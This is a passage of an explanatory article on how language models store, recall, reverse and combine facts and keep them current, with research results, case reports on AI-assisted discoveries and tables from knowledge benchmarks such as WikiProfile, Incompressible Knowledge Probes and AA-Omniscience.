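These models had to learn only about 0.1 per cent of Wikipedia. When the researchers added up to 16 times as many articles, the score dropped sharply, and the new facts seemed to be displacing the old ones. The researchers then raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and mixed in more ordinary text. The score recovered, even though the model spent no more training steps on the original articles and was also learning from many others. The model had enough capacity for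 the facts, but the first training method did not use it.

Lin's team then applied the method to 6 million Wikipedia articles and produced a trillion tokens of study material. They trained a model, WikiExpert, on four passes through this material and an equal amount of ordinary text. On SimpleQA, the wider test from which the 3,449 questions come, its score rose from 7.3 to 23.5 per cent. A Llama model 50 times larger scored 17.1 per cent.

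The study material is roughly 150 times as long as English Wikipedia, so an average fact may have appeared several hundred times over four passes. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, WikiExpert's 8 billion parameters should have room for most of the material, yet it still missed three-quarters of the questions. Its parameters may hold some of the missing facts in a form that the questions don't bring out. Supplying the documents still works much better. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered 91 per cent of the Wikipedia questions correctly when given the right article.

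### Memory layers and lookup tables

A standard transformer uses every parameter to process every token, so adding parameters to store more facts also makes it slower and more expensive to run. Several designs avoid this by using only some of their parameters for each token.

A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only one or a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a version with 32 experts per layer that used under 9 per cent of its parameters for any token. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, its capacity per parameter was lower than a standard model's by a factor of only 1.3, so the parameters not used for a given token also stored facts.

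Memory layers take the idea further by storing a very large collection of learned entries and using only the few that best match the text being processed. Lin and colleagues consider such designs especially interesting for making a model recall every fact in its training text.

Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, uses a simpler lookup. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) explains that ordinary transformers use their early layers to piece together familiar material that they could look up instead. Engram uses short sequences of tokens as addresses in a large table, and each lookup takes the same time however large the table is. The text alone determines which entries the model needs, so a computer can keep the table in its ordinary memory and fetch those entries in advance.

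The DeepSeek team found that models did best with a balance between the table and the experts. Their 27-billion-parameter model outperformed a mixture-of-experts model of the same size that used the same amount of computation.

These designs make capacity easier to add, but the network still has to learn the table's entries from training text. The entry for an unusual name can improve only when that name appears in the text, however large the table is.

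### Whether space or repetition runs out first

For the largest models, exposure is a tighter limit than parameter count. Filling a trillion parameters with founding years would take 1,000 exposures to each of 220 billion facts. If each exposure is a ten-word sentence, that is 2,200 trillion words of training text. Morris and colleagues mention a recent 8-billion-parameter model that trained on 15 trillion tokens, less than 1 per cent of that amount.

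Facts in the long tail get far fewer than 1,000 exposures. In Lu's experiments, models memorised almost no facts accurately with fewer than about 35 passes. Later training can also erase what a model has learned. One of Lu's models gave 21 per cent of companies' longitudes correctly, but none after the researchers trained it on who wrote which books.

A larger model can partly make up for seeing a fact only a few times. Basareh and colleagues found that the training a network needed rose steeply as they shrank it towards the smallest workable size, so a model with spare capacity should learn from fewer repetitions. Capacity matters more for small models, such as those that run on phones, and it would matter for any model that had to store far more than people have published.

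Developers can also create more exposures, as Lin's team did, if they pay for the computing. An ordinary database stores a fact the first time someone enters it. A network needs hundreds of repetitions because training changes its parameters through many small adjustments, and a superintelligence might learn in some other way.

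## Training experiments and case reports: combining and updating facts

Repetition can put a fact into a network's parameters without making it usable. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this by training a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people. In the simplest version, each person had one six-sentence biography, with the details always in the same order: birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. After training, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it (gave it a shorter second round of training) on questions and answers about half of the people. When tested on the other half, it answered 9.7 per cent of the questions correctly.

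More repetition did not help, and a model more than five times as large also failed after seeing each biography 1,350 times. Training succeeded when the text of each biography varied.

| Biographies of each person in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded but in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

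To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read a person's details from the model's internal activity partway through a biography. When the model was trained on only one wording of each biography, the classifier could rarely identify the employer until the word just before it. The model had linked the employer to the earlier details, roughly as "someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta", and a question that gives only Anya's name doesn't supply those details. When the model was trained on five varied biographies of each person, the classifier could identify almost all the details as soon as the name appeared.

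This also explains the few right answers in the simplest version. The model got a third of the birth dates right, and the birth date was the only detail that always came directly after the name.

The model also answered better about people with only one biography when other invented people had many varied ones, as celebrities do online. Mixing questions and answers into the training from the start raised the score to 86.6 per cent, even when each person had only one biography. Waiting until fine-tuning may be too late, because by then the network has stored the facts in a form it can't easily use to answer questions.

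### The reversal curse

A model can also learn a fact in only one direction, as Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, including one that said Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey Through Time*. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model then given only the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word. The effect was milder for real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time.

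This happens because training on the sentence about Barrington makes the film more probable after her name, but doesn't make her name more probable after the film. More text doesn't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many appear in only one order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens.

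Changing the training helps. Golovneva's team trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names left intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which learns by filling gaps in a text. GLM scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding a special kind of example to the training data is enough, even for a transformer with one layer.

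It is less clear that any of these models learns a fact as a single thing. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that had overcome the curse. They found that success required training in which the model had to predict the name, and that the model seemed to store the two directions separately. Such a model can answer both questions because it was trained on both, whereas a person who learns that Barrington directed the film can say who its director was without a second lesson.

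Current models still have some trouble with reversed questions. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on facts from Wikipedia. The models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but no worse when they could choose from four answers, so the facts must be in their parameters. A list of names may help because the model can test each name in the direction it learned. Thinking, the text a model generates before it answers, helped most in difficult cases such as these.

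### Joining two facts

Suppose a model has learned from one document that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Someone then asks where Russ's spouse was born. The question doesn't name Hay, so the model has to recall that she is Russ's spouse and then recall where she was born.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, built 693 such chains about invented people. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of every fact. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models the task. They tested the models on the other 243. When the models could write out their reasoning first, they stated that Russ's spouse was Hay and usually went on to give the right city. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance,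 although they could recall both facts perfectly.

The order of the layers does not seem to fully explain the failure. A transformer processes text through its layers in sequence, so it has to find the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. But if the facts lay in random layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have scored around 50 per cent. The model also failed when Balesni's team forced the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into the higher ones.

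They suggest instead that the network represents "Hay" differently in its two roles. In training, it learned to produce the name as an answer and, separately, to respond to the name as part of a question. A name that the network has prepared for output may be useless for looking anything up. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it back as ordinary text.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found much the same mechanism in a small eight-layer network. Its lower layers worked out the intermediate name, but the upper layers could use that name only if the second fact had already served as the second step in some two-hop training question. For a fact that the network had only seen alone, the upper layers had learned only to pass a finished answer to the output. When Zhang and colleagues ran the network's results through the same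 layers a second time, it began to answer the questions it had always failed.

That repair may depend on how the network learns. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) found that a standard transformer and a looped one both failed on a corpus designed for the test. They then built a new looped model that turns the intermediate name back into an input token. Two of its three versions answered almost perfectly when they were trained only on the answers. When the new model was trained on every word, as real language models are, its accuracy rose and then declined, even though it could still recall both facts.

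Training on combined facts helps a model combine facts only about the people that training covers, at least in small models. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, gave 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy each. For some of these people, they added two-hop statements, which combine two facts, to the training text. With the best mixture of training text, the model correctly answered 76 per cent of new two-hop questions about those people. It answered only about 1 per cent correctly for everyone else, even when it recalled single facts about them with 97 per cent accuracy. The result held across nine kinds of extra text and models with up to 774 million parameters.

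### Evidence that models can combine facts without thinking

Balesni's team also found conditions under which models could answer correctly straight away. Models could join two facts that had appeared in the same training document, or that were both in the prompt. They could also sometimes join an invented fact to a real one. For example, a model that had learned that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala was asked who created that person's favourite language. It answered such questions correctly about 20 per cent of the time. It had learned only about 65 per cent of the real facts, so it correctly answered nearly a third of the questions for which it had the necessary facts. This may be because its training data already contained real facts like these in many combinations, which would fit the results of Zhang and colleagues.

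Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) went further in *Connecting the Dots*, testing whether a model could reach conclusions that no single training document contained. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and five places identified only by labels such as "City 50337". The data included about 5,000 slightly inaccurate distances for each labelled place, all to cities at least 2,000 km away. The model could then often identify City 50337 as Paris, say which country it was in and name a food people eat there, without reasoning step by step or seeing the distances again. In other tests, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual tosses, or the definition of a function from examples of its output.

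The two sets of results are compatible. In the Paris experiment, thousands of training steps adjusted the network's response to a single label, and making that label behave like "Paris" was an efficient way to predict all the distances. The facts were therefore combined during training, whereas a two-hop question requires a network to combine two facts while answering. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability to combine facts during training unreliable, and the models failed to learn some of the functions, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared.

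Larger models have also become better at answering two-hop questions immediately. In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported that recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro, often answered two-hop questions about real facts, and sometimes three-hop ones, without reasoning first. His questions combined facts in ways that people were unlikely to have written down before, so the models probably hadn't memorised the answers. The small-network experiments therefore don't predict what the largest models do with familiar facts. Outside researchers can't repeat those experiments on the largest models because the developers don't disclose which facts appeared together in training.

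Models need a great deal of training to learn this skill. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) reports a test made up of seven short sentences. Three gave people's birth years, three each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the three years would score 33 per cent. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50 per cent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The version of Llama 3 that could join facts in Balesni's prompts was the same size but had trained on about 15 times as much text.

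A model that can think before it answers can now easily follow a short chain of facts like the one about Russ, but the chain still has to begin with a question that leads to the right first fact.

### Keeping knowledge up to date

A language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, so it has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. Developers call the date of the newest training text the training cutoff. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) note in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that models often answer questions about later events with outdated information instead of accounting for possible changes. For example, a model whose cutoff falls before an election can easily name the previous president when asked who is president now.

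The obvious remedy is to train the model on new text, but this can erase what it already knows, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is how Lu's model lost its companies' longitudes when it learned who wrote which books. Each parameter helps to store many facts, so an adjustment that improves one can damage others. Badhe and colleagues explain that rare facts are the most vulnerable because they seldom appear in training. They affect the parameters only slightly, and updates from more common text easily overwrite them.

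Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate about old ones. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues sorted question-and-answer pairs by whether Google's PaLM 2 model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of the two kinds. The model learned the unfamiliar answers much more slowly than the familiar ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell in proportion to the number of new facts it learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of this loss but left most of the new facts unlearned. Gekhman's team thought that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. Training it to give answers it has no basis for may teach it to make things up.

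Some researchers have tried to change a single fact by editing a model's parameters. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues altered the parameters that mattered most for the Eiffel Tower's location, so that the model placed it in Rome. The model then gave directions to the tower that fitted the new location. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such methods more widely in 2023, making 5,000 edits and asking the models about their consequences. For example, if the tower is in Rome, it is also in Italy. The edited models often missed consequences of this kind. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the parameters.

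The two-hop experiments suggest why. An edit changes one stored fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's city, but the network may have stored the tower's country separately, and it doesn't reliably infer one from the other. Any reasoner would face part of this difficulty, though. If the tower is in Rome, someone may have moved it there, or Gustave Eiffel may have built it there, and the two possibilities have different consequences for the history of Paris. Every new fact also has unlimited consequences, so a finite machine has to put off working out most of them until it needs them.

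Continual learning, the attempt to let a model keep learning without forgetting, has made progress since then. In October 2025 Jessy Lin, who led the work on Active Reading, and her colleagues trained a model with memory layers, updating only the memory entries that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with ordinary fine-tuning, but its score on a standard set of general knowledge questions fell by 11 per cent instead of 89 per cent.

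In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published a training method that takes advantage of how well models use text in a prompt. One copy of the model answers questions with a new document in its prompt, and a second copy learns to give the same answers without the document. The second copy forgot less than a model trained directly on the text, and it was better at questions that depended only indirectly on the new facts. One would expect this if the first copy works out some of the facts' consequences and the second learns them from its answers.

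Neither method has yet kept a model current through years of news, which would take millions of updates. For now, a developer can avoid the problem by letting the model search for documents. Catastrophic forgetting and the need for hundreds of repetitions both come from the way present networks learn, and a superintelligence might not have these limitations.

### Swanson's method and Patel's question

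In the experiments with invented people, the researchers already knew the links. A harder test is whether a machine can find useful links that nobody has noticed. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that such links exist. He called them undiscovered public knowledge because the facts behind each link had been published, but nobody had combined them.

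Swanson's example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. One group of medical papers reported that patients tended to have thick blood, platelets that clumped easily and blood vessels that narrowed too much. Another reported that fish oil made blood thinner, reduced clumping and relaxed the vessels. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help, and in 1989 a small controlled trial found that it delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

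He later turned the approach into a procedure, with Neil Smalheiser.

1. Choose a disease and collect the papers about it.
2. List the bodily changes that those papers associate with the disease.
3. Search for substances that other papers report as affecting the same changes.
4. Discard any substance that already appears in papers about the disease.
5. Have an expert judge which of the remaining links are worth testing.

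This is a two-hop question in which nobody knows the intermediate fact beforehand. The last step matters because most of the links are worthless. A drug can thin the blood without helping patients with Raynaud's, so the connection was only a reason to run a trial.

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why language models, which had memorised an enormous part of what people have written, had never, as far as Patel knew, made a discovery by connecting two things they had read. Many people have repeated the question since. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice that one paper's remedy fitted another paper's symptom. Amodei replied, roughly, that the models knew a great deal but were not yet skilled enough at putting it together.

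A weakness of Patel's comparison is that no such person exists. Doctors could have found the papers on fish oil and Raynaud's in the same library, but none made the connection before Swanson did. People can know two facts without ever thinking of them together. The writer Gwern Branwen suggested in 2025 that present models lack a way to bring such facts together. People's minds wander between tasks and occasionally connect two unrelated memories, whereas a model computes only when prompted. He proposed running models in the background on random pairs of ideas and having another model pick out the rare promising ones.

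The number of combinations limits this approach. English Wikipedia's 7.18 million articles form about 26 trillion pairs. A million copies of a model, each taking one second per pair, could examine them all in about ten months. At the same speed, those copies would need about two million years to examine every group of three articles. Even a superintelligence that knew every article would have to choose which combinations to consider, and it would miss some good ones.

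Patel's question also needs updating. In 2025 the non-profit FutureHouse described Robin, a system of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Robin read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and proposed treating it with ripasudil, a drug that Japanese doctors already use for glaucoma. People ran the laboratory tests Robin had suggested, and the drug had the intended effect on retinal cells. This is close to what Swanson did, although results from cells in a dish are much weaker evidence than a trial in patients. Robin also searched for papers as it worked, so its success is little evidence of what a model can connect from memory.

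### Erdős problems with forgotten solutions

The same distinction applies to a mathematical case from October 2025. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks which are still open. That month Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

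Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers, one of them about 20 years old, that solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

The episode was an impressive demonstration of search, but it is no evidence that GPT-5 could prove anything new, though machines have since produced proofs of their own. A paper that solves an Erdős problem may never mention Erdős and may use another field's vocabulary, so a search for matching words can miss it. The model had to recognise that two differently worded statements were mathematically the same. Bloom had studied the problems for years without finding these papers, which suggests that a good deal of published mathematics is effectively lost to the people who need it.

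This case is weaker evidence about memory because the model was using web search, and nobody knows whether it could have recalled any of the papers without searching. People also chose the problems and checked the results, so the ten successes don't show how often the model offered an irrelevant paper.

### Anthropic's disputed enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that its Claude model had found a pattern that, as far as the company knew, had never been published. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents running on Claude spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences for unusual kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for it and narrowed them down to 20 for a closer look. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a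 series of short DNA repeats beside the genes for one such enzyme and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says the group had not yet published its findings but had shared key parts of them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. He feared Anthropic had trained later models on this material. The company replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system.

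NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that nobody has established that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It also reports that earlier research had identified the enzyme, as Anthropic acknowledged, so the company's claim to novelty depends on the repeats beside it. Mestre says his group had found those too. A Russian report, The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, adds that his group had analysed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says its agents found for themselves. If so, the two searches could well have reached the same result without any leak.

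The strength of this evidence depends on whether Mestre's drafts reached Claude's training data. If they didn't, the result is good evidence of ability even though Mestre found the pattern first, because an unpublished pattern is as hard to find as one nobody has noticed. His claim would even support Anthropic's result, since a second group had seen the same pattern. If the drafts did reach the training data, the agents may only have recognised something from it. An outsider can't tell which happened without inspecting Anthropic's data.

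The biology is also at an early stage. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Anthropic's preprint has not been peer reviewed. People decided which enzyme to search for and did all the laboratory work.

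A fairer test of Patel's question would use a discovery whose date is certain. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1986, without web access, and ask it to suggest treatments for Raynaud's disease. If it proposed fish oil and gave Swanson's reasons, it could not have read the answer. They would have to repeat this with many discoveries and count the worthless suggestions too, because a model that proposes a thousand remedies will sometimes be right by luck.

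## Tests of released models: how many facts they can recall

Allen-Zhu and Li could measure what their models had stored because they wrote the training text themselves. The developers of released models rarely publish their training text, so outside researchers have to infer what a model has stored from its answers to questions. A wrong answer could mean either that the model never stored the fact or that it stored the fact but failed to recall it.

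### Facts that models store but cannot recall

Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, the test behind their results on reversed questions, to separate these two failures. It asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again, another Scottish band.

To test whether a model has encoded this fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to the words "along with bassist" and have it continue. A second version adds a question asking for the bassist's name. The model answers each version eight times, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half the answers to either version are right.

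To test recall, the researchers remove the text and ask four questions. Two have Paterson as the answer, and two give his name and ask for the band. The model has to get more than half its answers right on each. The researchers run these questions both with and without letting the model think, but always test encoding without thinking, since a model that thinks might work out a fact it hasn't stored. The other four questions are multiple-choice versions.

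The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without thinking. When models trained to think did so, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Even with thinking, the strongest models could not recall 11 or 12 per cent of the facts.

Rare facts were much harder to recall but not much less likely to be in the parameters. These are Gemini 3 Pro's results for the least and most viewed Wikipedia pages in the test:

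| | Least viewed fifth | Most viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 83.4% | 95.9% |

It is odd that thinking helps here, since naming a bassist takes no reasoning. Calderon's team found that thinking made a model's answers more consistent, which suggests that it doesn't work by varying them until a right one turns up by chance. The team believes that thinking helps a model find a fact it has already stored, much as a person may recover a forgotten name by going over where they heard it. Thinking recovered only 5 to 20 per cent of the facts that a model had not encoded, which fits this explanation.

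Making a model larger mainly helped it store more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. Over the same range, the share that it had encoded but could not recall without thinking rose to as much as 40 per cent.

The scoring exaggerates the gap between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two encoding tests but all four recall tests. If it had an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each recall test, it would pass all four only 81 per cent of the time. But there is still a gap on the direct questions alone, where GPT-5 failed to recall about 17 per cent of the facts it had encoded.

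The figure of 95 to 98 per cent also doesn't apply to Wikipedia as a whole. The facts come only from the opening paragraphs of articles, and Calderon and colleagues looked for facts that models were likely to have encoded. They discarded any fact if a web search turned up more than one answer to one of its questions.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Tests of more obscure facts give much lower scores. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of 200 by giving them to six models of increasing size. A question is in the first tier if the smallest model answers it correctly, in the second if that model fails but the next one succeeds, and so on. The seventh tier holds questions that even the strongest of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got wrong.

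Many of the harder questions are about when a museum, bridge or sports club opened. Others give a computer scientist's name, and the model has to supply the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. A model can't derive these answers from general knowledge, so it has to have stored them.

Li tested 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The average score across the tiers rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but the increase varied greatly between tiers.

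| Tier | Smallest reference model that answers correctly | Points gained per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | 2.2 |

On the seventh tier, the typical model scored about 8 per cent and the best models scored 22 to 28 per cent. Li warns that some of these right answers are probably lucky or partly informed guesses, and that at least nine of the questions are too easy for the tier.

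Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by 0.13 points a month once Li allowed for size, and the margin of error included zero. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. Developers have found ways to make small models reason much better, but those models have not learned a larger number of obscure facts.

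This fits the training experiments, in which each parameter could store only about 2 bits of factual information. Li also found that in mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token, which is expected if the idle experts also store facts.

### How far to trust the tiers

Li is the paper's only author, and has said that AI agents produced the first version's text, code and data in about four days. He wanted to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from how many facts they can recall. The first version's estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters.

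Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two serious faults. First, the code replaced negative tier scores with zero, which raised the scores of small models that guessed a lot. The original paper said the code didn't do this. Second, about 9 per cent of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Some, for example, might give a name that several researchers share. Correcting both faults cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, but Sturb and LawrenceC did not trust that figure either.

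Li accepted the criticism, dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 faulty questions. His revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, which is too wide to tell us much about the model's size. His finding that newer models recall obscure facts no better than older models of the same size matters more here, and it held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC made.

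The revised scoring also has a weakness, because it counts "I don't know" as ignorance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1 per cent, below the 72.6 per cent of the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85 per cent of the questions, compared with 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It may have known some of the answers but been too unsure to give them, so the scores of cautious models are best read as minimum estimates of what they know.

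### Why the two results are compatible

Calderon's team looked for facts that models had probably stored, while Li filled his top tier with questions that a very strong model had failed. A model can therefore have encoded nearly all of Calderon's facts and still miss three-quarters of Li's rarest ones.

Li's test cannot show how many of the missed facts a model has stored but can't recall, though the effect of thinking offers a clue. Thinking raised scores most on the third and fourth tiers and made no difference on the seventh. In WikiProfile, it often recovered facts that a model had encoded but rarely helped with the rest, so most of the seventh-tier facts that models missed are probably not in their parameters.

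GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score in Li's table of commercial models, 83.4 per cent. If Li's trend of 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters continued, a model with 11 times as many parameters would reach 100 per cent.

But 15.9 is the average of the seven figures in the table above, and the strongest models have almost nothing left to gain on the easier tiers. If only the top two tiers kept rising, at their present rates, the overall gain would be about 1.4 points per tenfold increase. Progress on those two tiers will probably speed up for a while, since scores on each tier tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Nobody knows when the speed-up will come for the rarest facts.

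A score of 100 per cent would also mean only that a model could answer these 1,400 questions. Li could then collect rarer facts and add an eighth tier.

### Famous subjects with little-known details

Models recall some kinds of facts about famous subjects better than others. Li compared questions about names with questions about founding or opening years. For subjects with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73 per cent of the names right but 47 per cent of the years. For subjects with articles in five or fewer, they got 30 per cent of the names and 26 per cent of the years right.

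His explanation is that the fact itself has to appear often enough, not just its subject. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but few of them say when it opened. Models knew the founding years of academic journals about 20 points better than Li would have predicted from the journals' prominence, and the founding years of towns and other places about 31 points worse. Journals and their dates appear constantly in reference lists, whereas a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article.

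Models also had trouble telling people apart. After Li adjusted for citation counts, they recognised 45 per cent of researchers with unusual names but only 23 per cent of those with common East Asian surnames. The two groups may differ in other ways that he didn't measure, and he can only infer how often a fact appears in the training text. Still, the pattern fits the experiments on invented people, in which exposure to a fact determined whether a model learned it.

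### Knowing more and guessing less

A simple count of right answers doesn't show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed a test of 6,000 questions to measure both knowledge and guessing. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct.

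An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers kept those that leading models found difficult. The models get no documents or web search. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each answer, and the researchers calculate three figures:

- accuracy = correct answers / all questions
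- hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly
- net score = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 80 per cent means that the model gave a wrong answer to four-fifths of those questions and abstained or was partly right on the rest. It does not mean that four-fifths of all the model's answers were false.

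In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39 per cent. A year later, the highest was 68 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). The table shows how often each model was right or wrong, calculated from the published figures with the formulas above. All figures are rounded.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
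|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *November 2025, first version* | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| *November 2026, version 1.1* | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly but gave wrong answers to most of the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer right answers but far fewer wrong ones, and had the highest net score. Someone who can check every answer might prefer Claude Fable 5.1, while someone who has to rely on the answers would be safer with Gemini 4 Carbon.

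A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence of knowledge. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, but its net score was not among the top three, the lowest of which was 46. By the formulas, it therefore answered at most about half the questions correctly. In the 2025 test, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have had a hallucination rate of zero, and its net score of zero would have ranked fourth among the 36 models.

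The rise from 39 to 68 per cent isn't an exact measure of progress, because version 1.1 has different questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to show differences between models, and most models score lower on the new version. The change probably makes the rise look smaller than it was. But the 2025 scores were low partly because the researchers had chosen questions that the models of the time found hard.

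There is little sign that models improved by learning the test questions, some of which Jackson's team published in 2025. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

### When sources disagree

The tests above all assume that each question has one right answer. Sources often disagree, especially about obscure matters, and someone who knows a subject well usually knows about the disagreement. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also know about such disagreements in *Blind Men and the Elephant*.

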